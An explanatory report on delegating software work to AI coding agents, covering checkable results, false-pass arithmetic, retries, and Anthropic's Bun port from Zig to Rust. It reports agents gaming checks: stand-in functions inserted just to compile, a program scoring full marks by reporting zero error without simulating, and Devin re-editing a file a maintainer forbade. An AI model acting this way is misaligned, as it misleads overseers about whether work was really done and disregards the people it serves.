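# Which software tasks can be left to AI agents: migrations, security fixes and the need for checkable results

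## What are agents being asked to do, and what makes a result verifiable?

A coding agent is an AI model that reads a software project's code, edits it, runs commands and repeats these steps until it judges the task done. Well-known examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub's Copilot cloud agent and Cognition's Devin. Earlier coding assistants suggested a few lines at a time while a programmer typed. An agent may work on a whole task for hours, then return a change that someone can accept or reject.

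GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, counted 110 million proposed changes in September 2026 that began with an AI agent's first draft. That was more than 40% of the month's total, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). At that volume, it matters a lot which work people can safely leave unsupervised, meaning that the agent works, or a project accepts its work, without a person reading each change. The usual advice is that the requirements should be clear and the result should be checkable. A task can meet either condition without the other, though people often treat them as the same.

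### From instruction to pull request

A developer starts an agent's work by typing an instruction or assigning the agent an issue, which is an entry in a project's list of bugs and requests. GitHub advises developers to describe the problem, state what a good solution looks like and point to the files that need to change.

The agent's software sends the instruction to a language model, along with a list of tools the model may use, such as a command line or a web search. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that the model in OpenAI's agent then produces either a request for a tool or a final message. If it requests a tool, the software runs the tool, adds the output to the text so far and sends the longer text back to the model. One task can involve hundreds of these rounds. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of an instruction to fix failing tests. The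 agent might run the tests to see which fail, read the error output, search for and read the relevant source files, edit them and run the tests again.

The loop ends when the model stops requesting tools and writes its closing message, so the agent itself decides when the task is done. In Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the agent reads the code, makes the edit, runs the tests and returns "something it believes works". O'Reilly's *Loop Engineering* describes a command that keeps an agent working until a written condition is met, such as every test in a certain folder passing. After each turn, a separate small model judges whether the condition is met, so the agent that wrote the code doesn't judge its own work. The condition is still only as good as the tests it includes.

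Finished work usually arrives as a pull request, a proposed change that the project's members review and then merge (add to the software) or close. Before the merge, it goes through several checks, meaning any procedures that accept or reject a result. The common checks test for quite different things.

Tests are small programs that run part of the software on a chosen input and compare the result with the one their author expected. They catch regressions (things that worked before a change and no longer work after it), but only in cases someone wrote a test for. An automated build compiles and assembles the software from scratch, which shows that the parts still fit together, but a payroll program can build without errors and still deduct the wrong tax. Scanners analyse code without running it and look for patterns that often lead to security flaws. They can find weaknesses that no test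 covers, but they can also flag harmless code.

*Configure Copilot coding agent's validation tools* (2026) describes how GitHub combines several checks in its own agent. Copilot runs the project's tests and its linter, a tool that finds style faults and simple mistakes. GitHub's security tools look for vulnerable code, outside components with known flaws, and passwords or keys left in the code, and a second AI reviews the change. Copilot tries to fix any problems these checks find before it asks a person to review the work. In June 2026, GitHub extended the security scans to code written by Claude and Codex agents, according to *Security validation for third-party coding agents* (2026).

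Human review comes last. Copilot cannot approve or merge its own pull request, and GitHub doesn't let the person who requested the work approve it. By default, the project's automated workflows don't run until someone with the right permissions has looked at the code and clicked a button to start them.

Human reviewers can notice things that no test covers, and they can be stricter or more lenient than automated checks. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) describes a case in which Devin changed a file in an open-source Python project and the maintainer replied, "Don't edit this file at all". The next revision still contained some of the edits, and the maintainer had to ask again before merging. The same maintainer later merged another of Devin's pull requests with little discussion after it had passed 13 of 15 automated checks.

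### Four kinds of task

Cognition's *Devin's 2025 Performance Review* (2025) lists migrations, security fixes, unit tests and small tickets as work that suits an agent.

A migration moves existing software to another language, framework, platform or build system while keeping its behaviour. A large bank, one of Cognition's customers, wanted to move hundreds of thousands of files off a proprietary framework for transferring data between systems. Each file took a human engineer most of a working week, so a team could not finish quickly, but agents can work on many files at once.

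The security fixes that companies give to agents usually begin with a scanner finding, a possible flaw reported by a scanning tool. Suppose the scanner finds that a website copies whatever a visitor types into a search box straight into a database command, so an attacker could type a command of their own. The agent must rewrite that code so that the database treats the visitor's text only as text.

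A unit test checks one small part of a program. If a shop gives free delivery on orders of £50 or more, a unit test might confirm that delivery is free on an order of exactly £50. Cognition describes a process in which people write a testing guide that covers a few hundred code repositories at a time, a group of agents writes the tests, and the code's owners check whether the tests cover all the logic.

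Small tickets are minor bugs and requests from a team's to-do list. Amplifying's *Devin*, a page that tracks the agent's public work, includes an example from the open-source project LiteLLM. The change moved tags that someone had typed into the wrong field of a form to the tags field.

People also use agents for work outside these four categories. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues sorted 9,428 agent pull requests in popular Python projects by subject and found that documentation, updates to outside components and tests were the most common. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) found that, of 33,549 agent pull requests, 14,450 added features, 8,106 fixed bugs and 3,887 changed documentation. Both studies draw on the same public collection of pull requests from 2025, so their results probably differ mostly because they sorted the pull requests differently. A new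 logging feature counts as "logging" in the first study and as a feature in the second. New features make up 43% of the second study's total, and they have no older version to be compared with.

### Clear requirements and checkable results

A requirement is clear when the person who asks for the work and whoever does it would agree on what counts as success. A result is checkable, or verifiable, when some procedure can accept or reject it reliably and with far less effort than redoing the work. An agent saves no time if an engineer takes as long to confirm that a file is correct as to rewrite it.

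Software researchers use the term "oracle" for a procedure that checks whether a program behaved correctly. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines the "test oracle problem" as the challenge of telling correct from potentially incorrect behaviour for a given input. A computer can run a program on a million inputs overnight, but knowing the right output for each is much harder. Where no automatic oracle exists, a person has to judge.

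Some tasks have both properties. When a company moves a payroll program to a newer version of Java, everybody's pay must come out as before. The old program still exists, so the company can run both versions on last year's records and look for differences.

A requirement can be clear even when the result is hard to check. A theatre might ask for a booking system in which two customers can never buy the same seat. Any fault may appear only when two requests arrive within the same thousandth of a second. Ordinary tests could run for a week without hitting that moment, so a clean result would be weak evidence that the system is safe.

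The opposite case is a manager who wants a sales dashboard fixed because it feels slow. A timer will show reliably whether a new version loads faster, but the manager has not said which pages matter, how fast is fast enough, or whether hour-old figures would be acceptable in exchange for speed. An agent could halve the loading time by showing yesterday's figures and still pass the check, because the timer tests only part of what the manager had in mind.

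A request to make a program easier to maintain usually produces a result that is hard to verify. Two experienced engineers may well disagree about what "easier" means, and the evidence emerges only over years, as other people try to change the code.

A developer can often fix a vague requirement in ten minutes by writing down what she wants. If there is no check, somebody has to build one or read the code, however carefully the requirement is worded, because nothing else will catch an unsupervised agent's mistakes. A weak check is a less obvious danger because it will produce false passes, which are wrong results that the check accepts.

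Results are easier to verify for some of the four kinds of task than for others. Migrations seem the easiest, because the old program defines the requirement and gives something to compare the new one against. For a scanner finding, anyone can run the scanner again to see whether the warning has gone, but that doesn't prove the flaw has been repaired. When the task is to write unit tests, the result is itself a check, so something else has to establish whether it is a good one. Small tickets are easy to check when they describe a specific fault, such as "the total is wrong when the basket is empty", but not when they are as open-ended as "tidy up the settings page".

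### Cognition's rule and the figures behind it

In a review published in November 2025, eighteen months after Devin's launch, Cognition wrote that its agent is strongest on work that has "clear, upfront requirements and verifiable outcomes" and that would take a junior engineer four to eight hours. Earlier, ITPro's *The world's first AI software engineer isn't living up to expectations* had reported that Devin completed only three of the 20 tasks that researchers at Answer.AI gave it.

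Hours are a loose measure of a task. For *Estimating the Productivity of an Autonomous AI Software Engineer* (2026), Cognition asked 126 users how long their completed sessions would have taken without Devin, and built a model to predict the answers. Only about half of the predictions came within a factor of two, partly because people work at different speeds and estimate differently. The four-to-eight-hour limit is probably best read as "up to about a day of well-specified work" for Devin in late 2025. Even then the limit was not strict, since each of the bank's files took human engineers far longer than a day.

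The review acknowledges limits to the rule. Devin could not take an ambiguous project from start to finish on its own judgement. For visual design, it needed specifics such as component structure, colour codes and spacing. It coped poorly when requirements changed partway through, and it usually did worse the more a user added after the start. Cognition says that a person has to review any outcome that is not straightforward to verify, such as the logic of the unit tests Devin writes or its reviews of other people's code. This seems inconsistent with including unit tests among the tasks that suit the rule.

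Cognition calls Devin "great" at resolving security scanner findings, whereas GitHub lists tasks involving security among those that developers may prefer to keep for themselves. The two positions are compatible if GitHub means work like redesigning a login system and Cognition means a long list of routine warnings, but neither company makes that distinction explicitly.

Cognition supports its rule with these figures:

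| Measure | Comparison | Devin | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests merged | 34% a year earlier | 67% | Devin's pull requests overall |
| Time per vulnerability | 30 minutes for human developers | 1.5 minutes | One organisation |
| Time per migrated file | 30–40 hours for human engineers | 3–4 hours | One large bank |
| Test coverage | 50–60% before Devin | 80–90% | Typical result at customer companies |

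These are Cognition's figures for its own product, and the company presents the vulnerability figure as a standout example. They measure speed, acceptance and coverage, but not correctness.

The two time savings would be substantial even if they were heavily overstated. But a fix that takes 1.5 minutes is useful only if it closes the vulnerability and breaks nothing else, and Cognition does not report how often that happened. It also does not report how many of the bank's migrated files behaved exactly like the originals.

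A merged pull request is some evidence of quality because the project accepted the change, but how much depends on who reviewed it. Outside estimates of Devin's merge rate range from 43%, in Mazloomzadeh and colleagues' 2025 sample, to 70%, in Amplifying's count for autumn 2026. Amplifying also found that a human other than the author had reviewed only 18.3% of the merged pull requests it sampled.

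Coverage is the share of a program's code that its tests run. A test can run a line without checking what it computed, so a rise in coverage from 55% to 85% shows that the tests run more of the program, but not whether they would catch a mistake there.

Cognition acknowledged much of this in its 2026 study, writing that hours saved do not account for quality and that an agent's contribution to a task is negative if it introduces a subtle bug that takes a long time to find and fix. The study excluded sessions whose pull requests were all closed without merging, which removes the clearest failures but not defects that people discover after merging.

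## Why does a reliable check decide how far an agent can be left alone?

When nobody reads an agent's changes, only a check can keep its mistakes out of the finished software, so how much work people can hand over depends largely on how good the check is.

### Checking can cost less than doing

Some answers take far longer to find than to check. An ordinary computer would need years to split a 600-digit number into two large prime factors, but it can check a proposed answer almost instantly by multiplying the factors. O'Reilly uses this example to explain why people can tolerate a machine that makes mistakes. If the answer is wrong, the machine tries again. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) applies the same reasoning to AI, arguing that its errors matter less when a solution is far easier to verify than to produce.

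In his 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei points out that the gap between the effort of doing a task and the effort of checking the result varies a lot. A sudoku takes a while to solve but only moments to check. Checking someone else's data-processing program can take as long as writing your own. Anyone can propose a new diet in seconds, but finding out whether it is healthy takes years.

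People can make a task easier to check by doing some work beforehand. Wei writes that reading a program to see whether it is correct is tedious, but a thorough set of tests makes checking it quick. Suppose writing the tests takes 100 hours and saves half an hour of reading per change. It takes 200 changes to recover that time, so the tests are worth writing for a migration of thousands of similar files but not for a one-off feature.

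### What a check does for the agent and for its owner

After each edit, an agent can run the tests, read the error messages and try again. Without tests it can only reread its own code, and the misunderstanding that caused a mistake may well stop it from noticing the mistake.

In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's model Fable 5.1 build a six-part set of tools for programming factory controllers, 7,520 lines of Python in all. The model then had to repair the system using only the kind of symptoms that an automated build and test run reports. The repairs took 80 rounds, about as many as writing the code had taken. The finished system passed all nine acceptance checks, one of which ran random programs through both the new system and a reference version. Their results matched on 298 of 300 programs, which was enough to pass,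 so the accepted system still had at least two unexplained differences.

A reliable check also saves people from having to read every code change. According to AAIF, an industry foundation for AI agents, the software company Datadog handles nearly 10,000 pull requests a week. If each took 15 minutes to read carefully, the reading would occupy more than 60 engineers full time. AAIF also describes a team at another company, A Place for Mom, that merged 2,822 pull requests in ten months. Its principal engineer, Austin Brown, uses the term "comprehension debt" for the problem that engineers finish two days' work in two hours but may not know the code well enough to repair it when it fails at night. A good check can establish that the code works, but it doesn't help engineers understand it.

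### Models learn most directly from work that a machine can score

Checks also influence what models are good at. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in a review of 2025 that training on automatically verifiable rewards had become a standard, major stage in building language models (quoted in Willison, 2025).

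Karpathy (2025), in *Verifiability*, argues that a model can practice a task only if it can restart from the same point, make many attempts efficiently, and have each attempt scored automatically. Traditional programming automates what people can specify, so on his account the main condition for automating a task has changed from a clear requirement in the 1980s to a checkable result now.

Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". He lists five properties that help:

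- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- a check takes seconds;
- many checks can run at once;
- the score tracks real quality closely;
- the score can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them.

Programming has most of these properties, at least where good tests exist. A training system can restore a project to its starting state, let the model try again and run the tests, thousands of times in parallel.

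Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most benchmarks, and that nearly all popular benchmarks are easy to verify. But he says hard-to-verify benchmarks would struggle to become popular, so there are few to compare with. The law is more convincing as an account of how training works than as a measured relationship. Karpathy says skills may carry over to work that no machine can score, but he treats this as a hope.

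The training argument helps explain why agents are often right about code, but a company can't use it to identify which results are right. An agent whose model learned from other people's tests might do excellent work on a payroll program that has no tests, but the company would still have to read the changes to find the bad ones. Weak checks can also do harm during training. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) warn in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that a model trained on an imperfect check may learn to exploit its weaknesses instead of solving the task.

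### How much is a pass worth?

Suppose an agent attempts many tasks of the same kind. Let *p* be the share of attempts that are right, *s* the chance that the check passes a right result, and *f* the chance that it passes a wrong one. Right results that pass make up *ps* of all attempts, and wrong results that pass make up (1 − *p*)*f*. The share of accepted results that are right is therefore:

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

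A check might accept every correct result (*s* = 1) and one wrong result in ten (*f* = 0.1). If the agent is right half the time, then out of 100 attempts the check accepts all 50 correct results and 5 of the 50 wrong ones. So 50 of the 55 accepted results are correct, or 91%.

On harder tasks the agent might be right only one time in five. Then 100 attempts would give 20 right results and 80 wrong ones, of which 8 would pass the check. Only 20 of the 28 accepted results, or 71%, would be right. The share falls because the same check receives more wrong results and passes the same fraction of them. A stricter check with *f* = 0.01 would pass fewer than one of the 80 wrong results on average and bring the share back up to 96%.

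Combining two checks that each miss one wrong result in ten would cut the miss rate from 0.1 to 0.01, provided that their misses are unrelated. A test suite and a comparison with the old program might come close to that rate, but two test suites by the same author probably would not.

Whether 91% is good enough depends on how much harm a wrong result does. Suppose each accepted wrong result does four times as much harm as a right one does good. In the harder case, the 20 right results gain 20 units and the 8 wrong ones lose 32, so the company would have done better not to use the agent. At that ratio, the company breaks even when 80% of accepted results are right. Stroebl and colleagues note that the ratio can be much higher than 1 where security is at stake, because a bug may become a vulnerability that attackers can use.

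The value of *f* also depends on which model did the work. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) compared 17 models on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. It used the original tests as the check and a much larger set of tests as the standard for correctness. The original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong answers from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from the far stronger GPT-4o, presumably because a stronger model makes subtler mistakes.

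Stroebl and colleagues found that a pass from a weaker model is less likely to be right. This is compatible with a strong model having a higher *f*, because a strong model makes far fewer mistakes to begin with. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and *f* is 0.31, the formula gives a 97% chance that a pass is right. For a weak model that is right 10% of the time, with an *f* of 0.015, it gives 88%. These models are old now, but a team that switches to a better model should still measure its check again, because the old figure for *f* may be far too low.

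### What happens when an agent retries until it passes?

When a check rejects a result, the obvious response is to try again. The table shows the effect of retrying over 10,000 tasks, assuming the agent is right half the time on average, *s* is 1 and *f* is 0.1.

| Procedure | Right results accepted | Wrong results accepted | Tasks still rejected | Share of accepted results that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
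| One attempt per task | 5,000 | 500 | 4,500 | 91% |
| Independent retries until a pass | 9,091 | 909 | 0 | 91% |
| Retries, with half the tasks easy (*p* = 0.9) and half hard (*p* = 0.1) | 7,577 | 2,423 | 0 | 76% |
| Retries, with half the tasks always right and half always wrong in a new way | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 50% |
| Retries that repeat the first answer | 5,000 | 500 | 4,500 | 91% |

With one attempt each, about 500 wrong results pass the check and 4,500 tasks remain visibly unfinished. With independent retries, every task eventually passes, and about 909 of the results are wrong. The share of accepted results that are right stays at 91%, because a passing attempt is equally likely to be right in any round. Iyengar derives the same limit and calls it a "precision ceiling".

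That calculation assumes that every task is equally hard and that each attempt is independent of the others. If some tasks are harder, the easy ones pass early and most of the retries go to the hard ones, where a result that passes is less likely to be correct. With the same 50% average success rate on the first attempt, the number of wrong results accepted can rise from 909 to 2,423.

Stroebl and colleagues found this kind of split in real data. For the model Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, they put 58% of tasks in an easy group, where the model was right 87% of the time, and the rest in a hard group, where it was right 13% of the time. The tests passed a quarter of the wrong answers. By the formula above, an answer that passes is correct about 96% of the time in the easy group and 37% in the hard one.

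They also worked out how many attempts an agent should make before stopping. They took 200 answers per task, gave one point for each accepted right answer and subtracted a penalty for each accepted wrong one. With a penalty of four points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they compared, even though they treated computing as free. At high enough penalties, the best number of attempts was zero.

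Retries can also be useless because an agent repeats the same error. If it misreads a request and writes the same wrong program each time, the tests will give the same result each time, so retrying adds cost without making a wrong program more likely to be accepted. The worst case is an agent that never solves a task but fails differently on every attempt, because each new wrong program might pass the check.

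Measurements suggest that the results of repeated tries at the same problem are usually strongly correlated. Iyengar reports that Llama 3 8B solved maths problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten tries would have produced at least one right answer for 96% of them. But the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems, so its success rates on the individual problems imply a figure of 61%.

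The check's own errors can also cluster. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) examined eight attempts at each maths problem by a small model and found a correlation of 0.53 between the checker's errors. The eight attempts therefore carried about as much information on those errors as 1.7 independent ones. According to *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026), any number of attempts with a correlation of ρ is worth at most 1/ρ independent ones, or about 1.9 when the correlation is 0.53.

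An agent working in a loop also retries, although each attempt follows from the last. The error messages may help it find the real fault or just adjust the code until these particular tests pass. A team that sees only the final pass can't tell whether it took one attempt or forty, so it makes sense to record the number of attempts and send a task to a person after a few failures.

### When the work and the check share a mistake

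Suppose a shop offers free delivery on orders of £50 or more, and an agent takes this to mean more than £50. It writes code that charges for delivery on an order of exactly £50, then writes a test that expects the charge. The test passes, so *f* is 1 for this mistake, even if it is small for others.

Adding more tests from the same source helps little. *Verification Trap* (2026) looked at cases where code and tests were based on the same false assumption, and measured how often the tests selected a wrong program when a correct one was available. Raising the number of tests from 5 to 30 left that rate unchanged on one set of problems and reduced it by less than three percentage points on another.

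Asking several AI reviewers has a similar weakness. In data Iyengar used, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers to maths problems convinced at least six of eight AI judges. A majority vote of nine judgements accepted slightly more wrong answers than a single judgement. On a set of difficult science questions, however, the majority vote accepted a quarter fewer, so more opinions can help when the judges don't all make the same mistakes. Teams would have to measure whether extra reviewers help on their own work.

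### Someone has to know the right answer

Nobody knows *f* exactly. To measure it, a team would need a way to recognise every wrong result, and a team that had one would use it as the check.

Tests only sample what a program does. A function that adds two 32-bit whole numbers has about 18 billion billion possible pairs of inputs, so trying them all at a billion per second would take nearly 600 years. People therefore choose a few inputs and hope that the rest behave similarly. In an example from Stroebl and colleagues, a model had to write a program that returned only the positive numbers in a list. Its program also cut off everything after the decimal point, but it passed because the original tests used only whole numbers. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) describes a programming-contest solution that passed the whole official test suite and then failed on a newly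 generated input.

More inputs are useful only if there is a way to check the outputs. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) illustrates the problem with a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. Given 1900, it returns no. To check that result, a test has to contain the fact that 1900 was not a leap year, and somebody has to supply that fact. This is easy for leap years, but for an insurance premium that depends on forty rules, working out one correct answer by hand might take an afternoon.

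Mughal and Bilal suggest asking what one would cite to defend a verdict on software. It might be a written specification, a separate program that does the same job, an earlier version, or only what a model learned in training. Tests based on the current code will catch later changes but not existing bugs, so they suit a migration but not a bug fix, where the old behaviour is the problem. Just over half of the 83 studies they reviewed used AI to judge software without any specification.

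Some failures are obvious without a specification. A program that crashes is almost always wrong, and a machine can easily detect the crash. But many programs produce wrong results without crashing, and a security patch can pass every existing test while leaving the vulnerability open.

Barr and colleagues call a check "sound" if it accepts only right results, so *f* is 0, and "complete" if it accepts every right result, so *s* is 1. An ideal check would be both, but they say this is not possible in general. They define each property against a "ground truth" that always gives the right answer, and this ground truth is unknown in all but trivial cases. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) adds that software may have no single ground truth, because engineers may disagree about what counts as correct behaviour. Even then, a team can use tests to find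 faults. Kaner, in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, treats such checks as useful guides that sometimes point to the wrong decision.

A check can also fail because it relies on figures reported by the program it is supposed to judge. Liu and colleagues asked agents to write a program that simulates fluid flow, and had the program report its own error on one measure. During an audit, they found that a 134-line program could get full marks without simulating anything. It evaluated formulas printed in the instructions and reported its error as zero. The strongest models had written real simulations, but the check could not have shown that. Recalculating such figures from the program's output would fix this problem.

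### What it costs to reject good work

In the examples so far, the check never rejected a right result. A check that does can become less useful even if it accepts no more wrong results, because a smaller share of what it accepts is right. Suppose it rejects half of the right results (*s* = 0.5). Out of 100 attempts by an agent that is right half the time, it accepts 25 right results and the same 5 wrong ones, so the share of accepted results that are right falls from 91% to 83%. On harder tasks, where the agent is right one time in five, that share falls from 71% to 56%.

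Iyengar measured the effect of wrongly rejecting correct patches on 492 real software issues. With one attempt per issue, an agent resolved 32.5% of them. When an AI judge screened the patches, this fell to 25.1% because the judge rejected nearly a quarter of the correct ones and the agent had no other patches to submit. Screening became worthwhile once the agent had several attempts per issue. However, missing and wrong patches count equally as failures in this measure, and a bank might well prefer a missing patch.

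Stroebl and colleagues consider wrongly rejected work the smaller problem, because an agent can keep producing solutions until the check accepts a correct one. That seems reasonable when the check rejects correct work at random. But if the check is wrong about the task itself, it will reject every correct solution, and the agent can pass only by submitting an incorrect one.

Faults of this kind may be common in new checks. While building and auditing their own checks, Liu and colleagues found 28 defects, of which 24 caused correct work to be rejected and 2 caused incorrect work to be accepted. In all but one case, they had at first blamed the model. Passing results may have received less scrutiny than failures, so the true share of defects that let incorrect work through could be higher. An engineer who trusts a check that wrongly rejects code will look for bugs that don't exist.

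One sign of a faulty check is that several models fail it in the same way. In one case reported by Liu and colleagues, three models gave identical foreign-currency figures that contradicted the reference answer, which included a scaling factor missing from the instructions. In another case, four models agreed on an answer that differed from the reference. The reference was right, but the check had measured the area of a self-crossing shape one way to produce it and another way to grade the models.

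## How is a large migration set up so that machines can check it?

Checking software is hard mainly because someone has to specify the correct results. In a migration, the old program can provide most of them. A team can give both versions the same input and require the new one to do what the old one does.

Anthropic published a guide to large migrations in 2026, after its developers had migrated ten packages of code, each with tens to hundreds of thousands of lines, in a month. The guide draws on two ports, which are migrations to another programming language. One moved Bun, a widely used program for running and packaging JavaScript code, from Zig to Rust. The other moved an internal tool from Python to TypeScript. Bun had a very large test suite that worked on both versions, but the Python tool had nothing comparable, so its developer had to build a check from scratch.

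### Why migrations suit agents

A large program may consist of thousands of files, and agents can translate many of them at once. Each agent can read the old file to learn what the new one must do. Old code is usually a fuller specification than any document, because it includes exceptions that programmers added years ago but never documented.

The checks also show what is left to do. When a compiler (the program that turns source code into something a computer can run) finds an error, it gives the file and line. A failing test points to incorrect behaviour. Each message can go straight to an agent as its next task, so nobody has to divide up the work by hand.

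A failed migration now does less harm, too. A company that abandoned a migration halfway used to end up maintaining two programs. Anthropic writes that the worst outcome now is deleting the new code and trying again, although a large attempt can still cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. This holds only if the team discovers the failure, because a port that passes its checks and then corrupts customers' data is worse than one that never compiled.

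### Building and testing the judge

Anthropic advises teams to build the check, which it calls the judge, before they translate anything. The judge has to work on both the original program and the translated one, and many existing tests don't. For example, a test in a Python project may directly call a Python function that won't exist in the TypeScript version. A test that runs a command and reads the output will work on either version.

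Claude can sort the existing tests into those that use the program from outside and those that depend on its internals. It then rewrites the outside tests so that they run on both the old and new versions. Rewriting can easily weaken a test. If the old test required a total of £41.20, the new one might require only that the total is a number. Other agents look for such changes.

The team then tests the judge itself by running it on the old program, which should pass, and on deliberately broken code, which should fail. The first run shows whether the judge rejects correct results, and the second shows whether it accepts wrong ones. Without the second run, a judge that accepts everything would appear to work. A few planted faults give only a rough idea of what the judge would miss, while mutation testing introduces such faults systematically.

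### From translation rules to a running program

The next step is to write a rulebook. If the new program will keep the old structure, the rulebook is mostly tables that give, for example, the Rust equivalent of each Zig construct. If the team is redesigning the program, the rulebook is a design document. Agents also map which files depend on which, so that they can translate them in a sensible order.

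The old code may lack information that the new language requires. In Zig, a programmer who reserves memory has to make sure it is released later, and may note which part of the program is responsible only in a comment. Rust releases memory automatically, but the code must make clear which part owns it. A Python function will accept any object with the right methods, whereas TypeScript needs a written description of what the object must contain. The team keeps a list of these gaps and how to fill them, so that hundreds of agents don't each make their own guess.

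A small trial tests the rules. In the Bun port, one agent translated three files using the rulebook, and another translated the same files as a senior Rust engineer would. A third agent compared the results and proposed new rules. The trial exposed two serious problems that would otherwise have spread through all 1,448 files. Anthropic recommends discarding the trial files and keeping only the improved rules.

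The full translation then runs as a loop. One agent translates a file, two others look for faults, and a fourth settles any disagreement between them. The translating agent leaves a marked comment wherever it is unsure. If the reviewers keep finding the same mistake, the team adds a sentence to the rulebook and has the agents translate the affected files again. The new rule also applies to files that no person has read, which corrections by hand would miss.

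At this point the new code may not compile. Agents first fix the compiler's errors, then start the program and fix whatever makes it crash, and finally run the judge and fix the differences in behaviour. How often they compile depends on how long compiling takes. The TypeScript compiler could check a piece of code in seconds, so agents ran it after every translation. Compiling Bun took minutes, so a script did it once for the whole program and divided the errors among the agents.

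### A million lines in eleven days

Jarred Sumner created Bun and joined Anthropic when it bought the project in December 2025. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) explains that Bun's Zig version kept crashing or leaking memory, often because the program used memory it had already released, released it twice or never released it. Rust prevents many of these mistakes. But Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and Sumner thought three engineers who knew the code well would need about a year to port it by hand.

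Bun's tests were unusually well suited to checking a migration. They are written in TypeScript and run on Bun as any user's program would, so they work whatever language Bun itself is written in. On Linux, the suite had 60,624 tests, which made about 1.39 million comparisons between actual and expected results.

Sumner spent about three hours discussing translation rules with Claude, which wrote them up as a guide. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. After the trial, up to 64 agents at a time worked on the port, using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

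The migration had several false starts. About two minutes into the full translation, agents sharing one copy of the code began to undo each other's work, and Sumner had to ban the commands responsible. Later, when he asked for all the code to compile, agents put empty stand-ins in place of the functions that wouldn't compile instead of fixing them. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours.

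The reviewing agents also found faults that the compiler could not. In one case, the new code called a library to close a connection and then immediately released the connection's memory. The library would close the connection a moment later, using the released memory. The code compiled and looked plausible. The reviewer saw only the change, not the first agent's reasoning, and was instructed to assume that the code was wrong.

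At one stage the agents had about 16,000 compiler errors to fix. When the full test suite first ran on Bun's test machines, 972 test files failed. Two days later, 23 did. The agents continued until every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor that Bun supports. Sumner merged the port, which added just over a million lines, on 14 May 2026, eleven days after starting.

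He reports that no tests were skipped or deleted in the port, and he checked for himself that the tests were really running. At least one test failed because of an improvement. It expected the error that the old version gave when it ran out of room reading a configuration file with 25,000 levels of nesting. The Rust version used less memory and could read the file, so it failed the test. The team presumably changed the test, since it didn't delete any.

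At Anthropic's list prices, model use before the merge cost about $165,000, or roughly 16 cents per line added. Sumner spent most of the eleven days watching the agents' output and changing their instructions. He read the translation guide and compared a lot of the Zig and Rust code side by side, but he does not claim to have read all the code.

### What the tests missed

By 8 July, the team had found and fixed 19 regressions. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

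One involved an assertion, a line that stops the program if something that should be true is false. The contents of an assertion always run in Bun's Zig code, but the kind of Rust assertion that Claude chose is removed from the program that users receive. One assertion also contained an instruction to add a file to a list. That instruction was removed too, so some web pages stopped updating properly while developers edited them, although everything worked in the version built for debugging.

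Another regression came from a temporary number that the agents never replaced. It cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects reached the new limit. The lower limit also exposed a mistake that the agents had copied from the Zig code. A third regression added a stray letter to the end of package names, so "oxfmt" appeared as "oxfmtr". The whole test suite had passed, even though anyone using the command would have noticed the error.

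Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, considers the test suite too weak to check the port. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), he asks why tests that missed so many bugs in the Zig code should be enough to catch them in a million lines of unreviewed Rust. AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) defends the port as a serious procedure, with written rules and a trial run. That description is fair, but it doesn't answer Kelley's question, because a careful procedure can still rely on tests that miss bugs. Sumner does not report testing the suite on deliberately broken code.

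Kelley's objection would be stronger if Bun were a new program. A port only has to be no worse than the original, and Rust's compiler now rules out many of the memory errors that the tests used to miss. Prisma, which runs customers' applications on Bun, had found that its database connections stopped working after an application woke from standby. Sumner quotes a Prisma engineer as saying that the Rust version handled both this problem and a memory leak perfectly.

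However, about 4% of the Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the programmer is responsible for some of the memory rules that the compiler normally enforces. Most of these blocks are a single line, often a call to a library in C or C++. The compiler also can't detect errors in ordinary behaviour, such as an extra letter at the end of a package name. Kelley is right that the port's protection against these errors depended on its tests.

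Getting from the merge to a stable release took much longer than writing the code. Anthropic started shipping the Rust version inside Claude Code on 17 June, and Willison (2026), in *Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now*, found the names of 563 Rust files in an installed copy. Other Bun users had only a preview. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, wrote on 27 July that Bun had gone 11 weeks without a stable release. Open pull requests from the project's bot had risen from 1,277 to 2,475 in 18 days. Lockwood also suspected that the $165,000 left out the cost of the machines that ran the tests.

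The stable version was released on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge, according to the Bun team's *Bun 1.4* (2026). It also contained many new features, so the port may not explain the whole delay. Two weeks later, Sumner's *Bun v1.4.1* (2026) listed fixes for at least 15 more regressions in the August release, including one that made Bun abandon some web requests before their time limit was up. The notes don't specify which regressions came from the port, so the 19 that Sumner counted in July are best read as a minimum.

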